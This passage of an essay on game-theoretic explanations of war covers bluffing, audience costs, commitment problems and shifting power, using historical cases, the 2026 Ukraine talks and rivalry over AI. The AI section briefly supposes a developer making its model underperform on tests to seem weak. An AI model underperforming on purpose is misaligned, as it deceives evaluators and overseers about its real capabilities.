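The London conference of 1935–36 failed without any comparable secret. Japan had said openly in 1934 that it wanted parity, in the form of one upper limit for all the main naval powers, and had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The United States and Britain refused because they had to cover more than one ocean, so equal fleets would have left Japan superior in the waters near its own coast. Japan walked out in January 1936. Confirming through codebreaking that Japan was not bluffing would not have saved the conference.

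That makes it a much better candidate for deadlock than Washington. One doubt remains, because Japan's alternative to a treaty was a building race against a country with far more steel and shipyards, which eventually outbuilt it by a wide margin. But the United States had not even built up to its treaty limits in the years before, so Japanese admirals could hope that Congress would not pay for a race. If they misjudged American resolve, there may have been a zone of agreement that they could not see.

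### What rivals cannot see in AI

A government trying to judge a rival's progress in AI has much less to look at than naval attachés, who could count hulls in a shipyard. Laboratories may keep their strongest models to themselves, and military uses are even more secret. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, but not how many of them are training a new model or how much AI is speeding up research on the next one.

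Published test scores, like stated minimum terms, can be misleading. DeepSeek's published scores made its model look much closer to the leading American models than the American government's tests did. A developer that wanted to seem weak could also make its model underperform on tests. States can lose some abilities by revealing them, as Japan would have if it had disclosed its war plan in 1904. To prove that a model can break into a rival's networks, a state would have to reveal the weakness the model exploits, and the rival would then repair it.

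Governments can hide their fears as well. Fear of a disaster lowers a state's minimum terms, so a privately alarmed government has a reason to sound relaxed. It might also exaggerate its alarm to persuade a rival to slow down alone.

More openness could make a deal easier. If shared tests brought two governments' estimates of the race closer together, they might see terms both could accept, which their differing estimates had hidden. But disclosure may also reveal a lead large enough to frighten the other side, or show it how to catch up. Leventoğlu finds that when only the powerful state knows the balance of strength, its rival may accept terms that it would refuse if it knew its own relative strength.

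Knowledge that only one side has can be dangerous even when the two sides are equal. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example with an untried military technology. Each of two countries has an offensive use for the technology, only a defence against it, or neither, with equal probability. A country with the offensive use beats a country with neither 90% of the time, but beats a country with the defence only 30% of the time. Every other match is even. Either country can attack, and if neither does, each keeps half of the prize. Suppose war costs each country 0.05.

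Suppose both countries have only defensive ability. Each puts its chance of winning at about 57%, averaged over the kinds of rival it might face. Both are therefore optimistic, but neither attacks. A rival with offensive ability would already be attacking, so a country's decision matters only if its rival has none, and against such a rival its chance of winning is 50%.

Suppose one country now acquires perfect intelligence about the other, and the other knows it. The informed country would never attack a defended rival, whatever its own abilities, so the uninformed country can no longer infer anything from its restraint. The uninformed country goes back to its average chance of winning, 57%, subtracts the cost of 0.05, finds that war is worth more than half the prize, and attacks. If both had learned everything, each would have known that the odds were even, and neither would have attacked.

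## Public red lines that cannot all be met

Bluffing doesn't change a government's real minimum terms, but a government can deliberately raise them by arranging to suffer if it accepts less than it has publicly demanded. The house buyer did this when he bet that he would not pay more than $16,000. Schelling called it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...".

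### How negotiators tie their own hands

Schelling pointed out that the bet is a weak device, because the seller could offer the man who took it a small sum to cancel it. If he refused, she could threaten to sell the house for $16,000, in which case he would collect nothing.

Negotiators can bind themselves by raising the expectations of a large group, which is harder to buy off than one person. Before wage talks, union officials sometimes persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 and that any negotiator who brings back much less must be incompetent. The officials cannot then settle for the $1.60 they expect the employer to offer without losing their jobs or their control of the members. Governments can bind themselves in the same way by rousing public opinion, or by negotiating when the legislature will not meet in time to change the law that limits them.

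The tactic requires publicity because voters cannot punish a concession they never hear about, so two governments that both fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret. The tactic's success also depends on timing. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, each able to swear an unbreakable oath in a letter. If one letter arrives before the other person has written, its sender gets his price. If the letters cross, the buyer may have sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, and they lose a sale that would have benefited both.

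### When both sides commit themselves

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it, and each loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. Each therefore expects 0.40 from fighting, so any split that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60 is better for both. Both leaders announce that they will accept nothing less than 0.60.

If backing down would lose each leader votes or authority worth 0.15, an even split is worth only 0.35 to each, less than the 0.40 from conflict. No other split works, because each leader needs at least 0.55 and the two minimums total 1.10. If the loss is only 0.05, an even split is worth 0.45 to each, and both can accept any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55.

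Each leader's cost of backing down, kA or kB, adds directly to that side's minimum terms. A zone of agreement therefore survives only if

kA + kB ≤ cA + cB.

In the example, the losses from conflict total 0.20, while the political losses from backing down total 0.30 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The rule assumes that leaders suffer these political losses when they concede but not when they fight.

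The tactic is tempting because it works well for a side that uses it alone. If only A's leader makes the announcement, and would lose 0.15 by backing down, A needs at least 0.55 while B still accepts as little as 0.40. Every remaining deal gives A between 0.55 and 0.60.

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford explained that both sides may set public red lines, despite foreseeing the danger, because neither knows in advance how hard it will be to back down. In his model, each side announces a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how hard backing down would be for it, and both then decide at the same moment whether to stand firm or concede.

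*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a simpler version in which both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, and backing down carries either no penalty or one larger than the whole prize. Suppose each side has a 30% chance of facing the larger penalty. B asks for half the prize, and A considers asking for 70% instead.

| Who can back down | Chance | A's share |
|---|---|---|
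| B only | 21% | 0.70 |
| Both, so they split the difference | 49% | 0.60 |
| A only | 21% | 0.50 |
| Neither | 9% | 0 |

The larger demand gives A an average of about 0.55, more than the 0.50 it would get by asking for half. B has the same incentive. If q is the chance that a side cannot back down, Dutta shows that the talks can fail with probability q², and that some risk of failure is unavoidable whenever q is below one half.

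The risk can disappear if both sides see each other's cost of retreat before they decide, and if moderate costs are possible as well as extreme ones. Each side then has a reason to ask for less, because a greedier demand leaves the rival less room to concede and makes it more likely to stand firm. Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Polls and rallies soon showed that Hazare would lose far more than the government by retreating, and the government gave way.

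When the penalties for backing down are known from the start, they affect who gets what but need not prevent a deal. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, considers two sides, A and B, that lose in proportion to how far they retreat from their demands. If each loses one unit for every unit it concedes, A's share can be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. If A's rate of loss doubles, the range rises to between one-half and three-quarters.

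### Voters and legislatures

The best-known account of where such costs come from is Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a public threat and then retreats loses support at home, and the loss grows as the crisis escalates. Fearon called these losses *audience costs*. In the example above, if they started at zero and rose by 0.02 a week for each leader, only an exactly even split would remain after five weeks, and no deal would remain after that.

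In Fearon's model, the leader whose audience costs rise faster is less likely to back down, so a rival has more reason to believe that leader's threats. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, where voters can remove a leader. The same mechanism could make a public promise of restraint more believable, including one about AI.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a *two-level game*, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and also with the people at home who must approve the result. Suppose B's government would accept a share of 0.40, but its parliament would reject anything below 0.48. If A needs only 0.40, a deal is still possible, and the parliament's demand improves B's terms by raising the least it can receive from 0.40 to 0.48. But if A's legislature insists on 0.55, the two legislatures' minimums add up to 1.03, which is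 more than the whole, so no deal can pass even though both governments would sign one.

Past crises are a poor guide to how severely voters punish empty threats, because leaders who expect severe punishment avoid making such threats. Michael Tomz therefore measured the punishment with a survey experiment in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked a sample of American adults to judge a president who did nothing while one country conquered another. Disapproval was 33% when the president had stayed out from the start and 49% when he had first threatened to drive the invader out. Because he did nothing in both versions, the difference of 16 percentage points is the effect of the empty threat.

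Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two such experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). One used a hypothetical territorial dispute, and the other reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But vague tough talk raised approval even when no action followed, and so did the argument that restraint now would bring success later. A Chinese leader can therefore incur audience costs but has ways to avoid them.

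Historical studies have found less support for the theory. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that left them no way out, and the public cared more about the policy itself than about whether it matched the leader's words. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them.

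Defenders of the theory can reply that punishment is rare because leaders fear it, which would explain why few have suffered for empty threats but not why the records contain so little sign that leaders or their opponents were thinking about audience costs. The experiments and the histories are compatible if voters dislike empty threats but leaders usually word their threats so that they can still back down. In that case, public red lines should eliminate the zone of agreement less often than the arithmetic alone suggests.

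### Holding out for a lasting deal

A state may also refuse acceptable terms because it hopes the other side will give in first. Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the longer a deal is expected to last, the more tempting it is to hold out.

Suppose one version of a treaty gives state A 0.55 a year and state B 0.45, and another reverses the shares. Without a treaty, each gets 0.40 a year. If A holds out for a year instead of accepting the worse version now, it gets 0.40 rather than 0.45 that year but may win an extra 0.10 in every year that remains. If the treaty would expire three years from now, two years would remain, and waiting is worthwhile only if B is at least 25% likely to give in during the first year. If the treaty would expire in 21 years, a 2.5% chance is enough. B can make the same calculation, so both may wait for a long time.

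States that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating, which makes a treaty easier to enforce once they sign it. But that expectation also makes them more stubborn about its terms.

Governments also often refuse to concede because, they argue, one concession will only invite the next demand. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, quote Pericles making this argument to the Athenians, then examine a model in which a state can demand more after its rival has accepted an offer.

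Suppose A and B again have even odds, and war would cost A 0.1. It would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. If A thinks the higher cost is more likely, its best demand is 0.80, which B accepts only if its cost is high. Accepting reveals that high cost, but A cannot gain by asking for more because 0.80 is already the most B would concede. Pericles' warning therefore fails in this model, where the balance of power stays the same. It could still hold for a concession that makes the next war easier for A to win, such as the surrender of fortified land.

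### The negotiations over Ukraine

The talks on ending Russia's war in Ukraine show how hard it is to judge red lines from outside. The main territorial dispute is over the Donbas, an eastern region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk when Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi on November 10, 2026 (Zoria, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Ukraine refuses to give up the land but offers to stop fighting along the current front line. On November 16 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, ruled out any ceasefire (NV, *Kremlin rejects potential ceasefires with Ukraine*, 2026).

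Russia also rejects Ukrainian membership of NATO. On December 5, 2026, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia could "never, ever" tolerate it, according to N1's *Lavrov u Dohi citirao Trumpa i poslao oštru poruku Zapadu*. Fakti.bg's *Lavrov* notes that Ukraine made joining a constitutional goal in 2019. NATO calls Ukraine's path to membership irreversible but has no consensus on admitting it.

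Taken literally, these positions rule out any agreement, but some have proved less firm than they sounded. In October, Reuters reported that Vladimir Putin would return to talks only once he had the rest of the Donbas, according to РБК-Україна's *Путін не піде на переговори без Донбасу*. Russia returned to talks in November without having taken it.

Russia's private and public statements also differ on how to protect Ukraine after the war. Minval Politika's *Кремль готов обсуждать гарантии Украине, но требует исключить войска НАТО* summarizes a Washington Post report that Putin had privately accepted the idea of guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, provided that no NATO troops were stationed in Ukraine. On November 20, however, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia could not accept anything close to NATO membership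 for Ukraine, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Nga giữ lập trường phản đối Ukraine gia nhập NATO*. Ryabkov may have been seeking more in return for a concession that Putin was ready to make, or Putin may have hinted at a concession he did not intend to make.

Ukraine's position on territory is also somewhat flexible. In December 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky published a 20-point draft that raised the possibility of a free economic zone in the part of the Donbas that Ukraine holds. Both armies would pull back, and international forces would monitor the area. Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở"* reports that Zelensky wanted voters to approve the zone in a referendum, after a ceasefire of at least 60 days.

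The United States has changed its proposals the most. In October, Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) described an outline in which Ukraine would give up its bid for NATO in exchange for investment and European Union membership, and Russia would get relief from sanctions. At the November talks, American negotiators instead asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it could join NATO. American officials had previously ruled out NATO membership, and Zelensky concluded that it was under discussion again, according to Inquisitr's *Zelenskyy says US asked if Ukraine would leave Donbas to join NATO* (2026).

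This was an attempt to link issues, like the trade of missiles for a strait. It can work only if Russia wants the rest of the Donbas more than it wants Ukraine kept out of NATO, and Lavrov's statement suggests otherwise. Jared Kushner, one of the two main American negotiators, said on November 25 that he did not expect the outcome to be NATO membership but that anything was possible, N1 reported.

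Zelensky's reply fits Putnam's two-level game. The Brussels Times' *US offered NATO membership for ceding Donbas, Zelenskyy claims* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I do not have the right to decide this on my own." He promised to consult the public if the United States and its allies formally confirmed the plan. Minval Politika reports that he would hold a referendum on a package with reliable guarantees, money for reconstruction and no limit on the size of Ukraine's army.

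The need for a vote strengthens Zelensky's bargaining position, because he can say the public would reject poor terms. It also gives him a way to accept a withdrawal that he has publicly refused. But if a vote requires a ceasefire and Russia will not agree to a ceasefire before a settlement, the two sides are also deadlocked over how Ukraine could approve a deal.

Time pressure gives both Russia and Ukraine reasons to wait. Washington wants a deal by early January, when the Democrats take control of Congress, according to a Financial Times report cited by Proto Thema's *«Ο χρόνος τελειώνει»*. One European official said that the Americans were in a hurry and Putin was not. American envoys have told Moscow that it may be offered worse terms under the new Congress, which could send Ukraine more aid. If the envoys are right, Ukraine has a reason to hold out past January. Donald Trump denies setting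 a deadline, according to Главред's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас*.

As of December 5, the parties had set no date for another round. Even American officials disagreed about the prospects. On December 2, Kushner described "very, very positive progress" on guarantees for Ukraine. The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious about peace, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*.

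An outsider cannot work out the real minimum terms from these statements, partly because governments may be bluffing. A bluff may also become a real red line once the public believes in it, so even an accurate secret report on a government's terms can go out of date. As in Crawford's model, leaders themselves may not know how much a retreat would hurt them until they are close to making one.

A long-held position can also be mistaken for a new concession. On November 29 Trump agreed with a reporter that Zelensky's willingness to stop at the current front line was progress, although the Kyiv Independent notes that this had long been Ukraine's position. Actions are usually better evidence than statements. Russia's return to Abu Dhabi showed that it would talk without first getting the rest of the Donbas, but not that it would sign a peace agreement without it.

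## Shifting power and promises that cannot be trusted

Two governments can know each other's minimum terms exactly, make no public threats, and still fight because one of them is growing stronger. Suppose A has a 30% chance of winning a war today and will have a 60% chance next year. A settlement that reflects today's odds will soon give A less than it could win by force. A can promise to keep to the terms, but no court will enforce the promise, and both sides know that A will want to break it. If B attacks while the odds still favour it, it starts a *preventive war*, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

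The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon, who quotes him, more cautiously thinks fear of decline usually makes a government more willing to risk war, while other causes, such as hidden information, also help bring the war about.

### The peace that a declining state fears

In Fearon's argument, a declining state, B, attacks now to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival, A, has grown stronger. B doesn't have to expect an attack from A, though people often assume that this fear is the motive. War will still be costly for A after it has grown, so A may never start one. It will demand more, and B will have to agree.

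Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to gain great leverage over the United States, which depended on oil, even though it would not have invaded. People could predict higher prices without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions, because there would have been fewer sellers.

Neither side has to be mistaken. Unlike the rivals in Blainey's account, A and B agree about their relative strength, and B has a reason to fight because both expect A to grow stronger. B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain no leverage by growing. But next year B will prefer the worse terms to a war it would probably lose.

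### Powell's condition

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) identifies the same problem in models of different kinds of conflict. In one, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority holds power during a recession and wants to prevent a coup by promising the rich low taxes. Once the economy recovers, the threat of a coup will pass and the majority will have no reason to keep taxes low, so the rich act before then. In Fearon's model of civil war, a temporarily weak government would offer rebels control of their region, but would take it back after regaining its strength.

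In all these cases, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits that arrives each round, and they cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in a share of the stream, but doing so destroys some of it, and the share each can lock in changes over time. Under Powell's condition, bargaining fails if the amount one side can seize by force rises in a single round by more than the surplus from peace, which is what would remain if each side received exactly what it could get by fighting.

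Let V be today's value of the whole stream, and let MA and MB be what A and B can each expect from fighting. As before, δ is today's value of 1 received one round later. If A is the rising state, the two sides will fight when

δ × MA(next round) − MA(now) > V − [MA(now) + MB(now)].

Suppose each round brings benefits worth 1 and δ is 0.95. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. War destroys 20% of it and gives the remaining 16 to the winner. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.6 from the next round on.

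If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 16 = 11.2. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole of this round's benefit, which is 1. From the next round on, A can expect 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves B at most 10.4. That is worth 0.95 × 10.4 = 9.88 today. Waiting therefore gives B at most 1 + 9.88 = 10.88, so it fights.

Powell's formula gives the same answer. The left side, the shift, is 0.95 × 9.6 − 4.8 = 4.32, and the right side, the surplus, is 20 − (4.8 + 11.2) = 4. The shift exceeds the surplus by 0.32, which is also the difference between 11.2 and 10.88.

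These figures assume that A will later settle for the least it would accept, which is the assumption most favorable to peace. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, has the rising state, here A, make the offers instead. A then leaves B with only what B could win by fighting, which is 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 from the next round on. Waiting is now worth only 1 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 7.08 to B, so a much smaller shift in power would be enough to cause a war.

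### Whether a slow shift is safe

If A's chance instead rises in two steps, from 0.3 to 0.45 and then to 0.6, A can give B everything for two rounds instead of one. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 × 10.4, or about 11.34, to B. This is more than the 11.2 B could get by fighting, so peace holds. If A makes the offers, keeping the peace takes 11 equal steps.

A recession can undo the benefit of a slower shift in power, because it leaves A with less to give. If it cut the first round's benefits from 1 to 0.6, waiting would be worth about 10.94 to B and war about 10.98, so B would prefer war. The whole stream of benefits would lose only 2% of its value, but the loss would come in one of the two rounds when A needed to be generous.

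Two good rounds also matter less to a state that cares more about the distant future. With δ at 0.99, A would have to spread its rise over nine rounds to keep the peace, and with δ at 0.999, over 87. No fixed number of rounds is enough for a state that is almost perfectly patient. War today would give it an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round, while the most it could keep per round once A has finished growing is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. A few rounds of larger shares before then don't change that comparison.

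*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Colin Krainin, 2017) argues that a gradual shift in power can lead to war because of its total size, even if the shift in each round is too small to do so under Powell's condition. That condition covers only one round at a time. In the example with two steps and δ at 0.99, A's gain from each step is worth less than 12, while the surplus from peace is 20. Yet B can expect 56 from fighting at the start and only about 53 from waiting. A rise that takes decades is therefore safe only if governments care little about what happens decades from now.

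For very patient states, the condition for war reduces to

(p2 − p1)(1 − d) > d,

where p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and d is the fraction of the stream that war destroys. If d is 0.2, A's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys a third of the stream, it has to rise by more than 50 points, and if war destroys half, no shift is large enough. A preventive war between nuclear powers would therefore make sense in this model only to a government that expected to escape most of the damage.

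Powell himself doubts that shifts this large occur often. A state that sees its rival growing can usually spend more on its own forces, which offsets part of the change. He finds the strongest statistical support for his mechanism in American state politics, where parties are more likely to limit what their successors can do when they expect to lose power soon. But a party there can gain control of a legislature overnight by winning a few seats, while the strength of countries usually changes more slowly. An ally changing sides is one exception. A new technology might be another, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems could cause a war before one state develops superintelligence.

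### Factions at home

Power can also shift inside one of the states. In Powell's 2006 model, the faction that governs A must share the country's wealth with domestic rivals, and winning a war would improve its chance of staying in office. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the stakes. The faction in office keeps 90% of whatever A has, and the other faction gets the rest. The governing faction has a 50% chance of keeping office under peace and a 90% chance if it wins a war.

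A as a whole should accept any share above 0.54, and B would concede up to 0.64. But A's governing faction will not settle for less than about 0.89, because peace would greatly weaken its hold on office. The other faction would promise to share the benefits of peace generously if it came to power, but it could not make that promise credible. A's government therefore goes to war, even though peace could have left both factions better off.

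### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift instantly if attacking first greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Fearon compares two such states to gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a duel. The gunslingers cannot build trust through repeated dealings, because one who wrongly trusts the other will be killed.

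Suppose A wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if B does, and fighting loses each side 0.1 of the stakes. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the stakes. B wins 60% of the time if it attacks first, so it needs at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. These minimums add up to 1.1, which is more than the total stakes, so no division is self-enforcing.

The two sides still have something to gain from an agreement. If they attacked at the same moment and A's chance was 0.55, war would be worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, and any division that gave A between 0.45 and 0.65 would be better for both. But whichever division they chose, at least one of them would do better by launching a surprise attack. In general, a self-enforcing division exists only if

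pf − ps ≤ cA + cB,

where pf is A's chance of winning if it attacks first and ps its chance if B does.

Powell shows that this is another case of shifting power. A government that chooses to talk instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the example, that choice would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4, even if neither side built any weapons.

This commitment problem arises only if attacking improves the odds of victory. Fearon finds that if attackers merely suffer less damage than defenders, fewer ways of dividing what is in dispute will keep the peace, but no commitment problem follows. New weapons might also make total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring the attacker. States that care most about survival would then have more reason to avoid war.

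Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every deal. Even in July 1914, European leaders, who held extreme views of that advantage, did not reason that one side would attack whatever diplomacy achieved. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. If A had a 0.6 chance of winning when attacking and a 0.5 chance when defending, a deal would have to give A between 0.5 and 0.6 of the stakes. That range is half as wide as it would be without a first-strike advantage, so a bluff or a wrong guess could more easily cause a war.

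### Land that changes the balance

Some concessions make the state that receives them stronger. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stakes, so each can expect 0.40 from fighting. A holds only 0.35 of the land and is therefore dissatisfied. B could satisfy A by giving up 0.05 in ordinary farmland and keeping 0.60.

But suppose the only land that B can offer includes a fortified ridge, and holding the ridge would raise A's chance of winning to 0.8. A could then insist on 0.64, which would leave B with no more than 0.36. B would do better to fight for 0.40 now. B would be fighting because of what A would ask for next, but an outsider who saw it go to war over a twentieth of the land might conclude that the ridge was sacred or indivisible.

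Concessions that strengthen a rival don't always lead to war. In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that if each small piece of land changes the odds only slightly, the stronger bargainer can take the land piece by piece without a fight. Suppose A's chance of winning always equals its share of the land, B's cost of war equals two years' income from all the land, and δ is 0.9. A can then demand another 2% of the land every year, because giving up 2% is never worse for B than war. If B started with half the land, it would have a fifth left after 15 years, and war would then cost it as much as it could expect to win.

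War becomes likely when control of one piece of land would suddenly shift the odds of winning, as a mountain pass or a river crossing might. How large the shift has to be depends on which state has the stronger bargaining position. Powell finds that patient states may fight over a shift of any size if the dissatisfied state can dictate terms. If its rival can dictate terms and war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the shift has to be at least 25 percentage points.

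The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 fit this pattern. Moscow wanted the islands near Leningrad, a naval base at Hanko and part of the Karelian Isthmus, where Finland had its main defences. In return, it offered a larger area farther north. That would have compensated Finland for the lost territory, but not for being easier to invade. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet garrisons that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Finland lost more land in the war than Moscow had first demanded, but it stayed independent. The fate of its neighbours suggests the Finns had good reason to distrust a limited demand, though it does not prove that Stalin had already planned to take the whole country.

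### Britain and Germany, 1938–39

If hidden information were the only obstacle to peace, a government that learned exactly what its rival wanted should always prefer to concede it than fight. War should then become less likely as each side understands the other better.

Powell argues that Britain's experience with Germany was the opposite. After Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought that taking Austria and the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he was not certain. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, including that border region at Munich in September, hoping to find a point at which Hitler would be content.

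After Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, British leaders were much surer of what he wanted. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote to Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. In Powell's reading, Britain fought because it had learned what kind of adversary Hitler was, so better information had made war more likely.

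The strategic value of the land helps explain why Britain could not simply concede it to keep the peace. Czechoslovakia had strong border defences and a large arms industry, and Germany would have drawn further strength from Poland and beyond. Each concession would have made the next demand harder to refuse. Hitler also expected Germany's relative strength to decline eventually. In November 1937 he told his commanders that it would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he was determined to solve what he called Germany's problem of space by then.

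A supporter of the hidden-information account could reply that Hitler misjudged Britain. He thought it would probably back down over Poland as it had over Czechoslovakia. On August 25, 1939, he ordered an attack for the next day, but he called it off less than four hours later after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He wanted time to see whether he could keep Britain out, and he attacked a week later.

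Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have forced a crisis over Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had been sure that Britain would fight, but he thinks such certainty would have changed only the date of the war. In May 1939 Hitler told his commanders that he did not expect a peaceful settlement with Britain in the long run. When Britain refused to negotiate after the fall of France in 1940, he could no longer have doubted that it would stand firm, yet he ordered an air offensive and preparations for an invasion.

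Powell's evidence is stronger for Britain than for Germany. In the summer of 1940, Hitler was already at war with Britain, which had lost its main ally. His willingness to attack Britain then is little evidence of whether he would have chosen to fight Britain and France together in 1943. Powell acknowledges that his conclusion is a judgement about something that never happened.

Fearon (2007) notes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they did not believe any deal with Hitler would hold. He adds that most wars between states nevertheless end in a negotiated settlement, as do perhaps a third of civil wars. If commitment problems alone explained war, fighting should end only when one side won or something from outside made a deal enforceable.

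Fearon therefore combines the two causes. In his model, a government does not know whether it faces weak rebels, whom it might destroy, or strong ones, whom it cannot. It wants to make a modest offer that only weak rebels would accept. But by accepting, the rebels would reveal their weakness, and the government could then cut the offer. If weak rebels have an 80% chance of surviving each round of fighting, and δ is above about 0.56, there is no offer that only weak rebels would accept. The government instead fights for a time without making a serious offer, and if the rebels survive, it proposes terms that both kinds would accept.

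### Two laboratory tests

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley used an experiment with students and small sums of money to test an implication of Fearon's model. If one side is growing stronger, the expectation of meeting again should make the declining side more likely to fight. Earlier writers on cooperation, including Oye, had argued that people who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate.

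In Fearon's model, B rejects every offer in the first round if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Tingley set A's chance of winning at 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards, and the cost of fighting at 0.2 for each side. The chance that a pair would go on to another round, δ, was 0.7 for half of the 72 participants. This makes the left side of the formula 0.19 and the right side 0.018, so B should always fight. For the other half, δ was 0.3, which makes the left side negative, so A should offer B 73% of the prize in the first round and B should accept.

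The players met anonymously over computers. A proposed a division, and if B rejected it, the computer drew the winner of the entire prize at the stated odds. Each player played everyone else in the session once, and then the series began again.

| Share of first-round offers that B rejected | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first series | 54% | 55% |
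| All offers, second series | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first series | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second series | 61% | 35% |

Across all offers, the difference between the groups appeared only once players had some experience, but for generous offers it was there from the first series and then grew. A sense of fairness can hardly explain it, because in both groups B was turning down most of the prize. Shifting power explains the difference between the groups better than it explains how much they fought overall. The model predicted that B would reject every offer in one group and none in the other, but even with little chance of another round, players in the second series rejected half of all first-round offers, partly because A offered an average of only 63% instead of 73%.

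Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) compared the effects of the commitment problem and hidden information by introducing each separately in bargaining games. Conflict became much more common when players could not commit to a future division. While power was shifting, however, it made no significant difference whether one side had private information. This supports Powell's suspicion that researchers had paid too much attention to hidden information. It does not show that hidden information is harmless when the balance of power is stable, where most of the theory about bluffing applies.

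### Japan in 1941

Quek checked whether his laboratory result was realistic by examining Japan's decision to attack the United States. Japan's leaders knew that the American economy was many times larger than their own and that Congress had approved an enormous expansion of the U.S. Navy in 1940. Their planners expected the Japanese fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944.

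The loss of American oil sped up Japan's decline. Japan bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off sales in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. On November 5, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told a conference held before the emperor that the armed forces would have no oil left in two years. Each month that Japan kept negotiating, it used up part of the reserve it would need for a war.

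In principle, the United States could have sold oil in exchange for a Japanese withdrawal, but each side had reason to doubt that the other would keep such a bargain. Japan would have had to give up its conquests first and then rely on Washington to keep selling oil, while becoming too weak to object if the sales stopped. Washington had to consider that Japan might use the oil to fill its reserves and then resume its advance.

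The case does not fit the model perfectly. In the model, power shifts by itself, but part of Japan's decline resulted from an American decision that Washington could have reversed. Japanese leaders also seriously misjudged American resolve, hoping that early defeats would persuade Americans to accept a compromise. Shifting power explains why they felt they had to decide in 1941, but their decision to fight also depended on this hope, without which war would have looked much worse to them.

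### Making the promise credible

A rising state can try to avoid a preventive war by giving up some of its future strength. In the worked example, A's chance of winning was going to rise from 0.3 to 0.6. If A could reliably stop at 0.57, B could expect about 11.34 from waiting and would not attack. Even after giving B the whole of the first round, A could expect about 8.7 from peace, compared with 4.8 from a war fought now.

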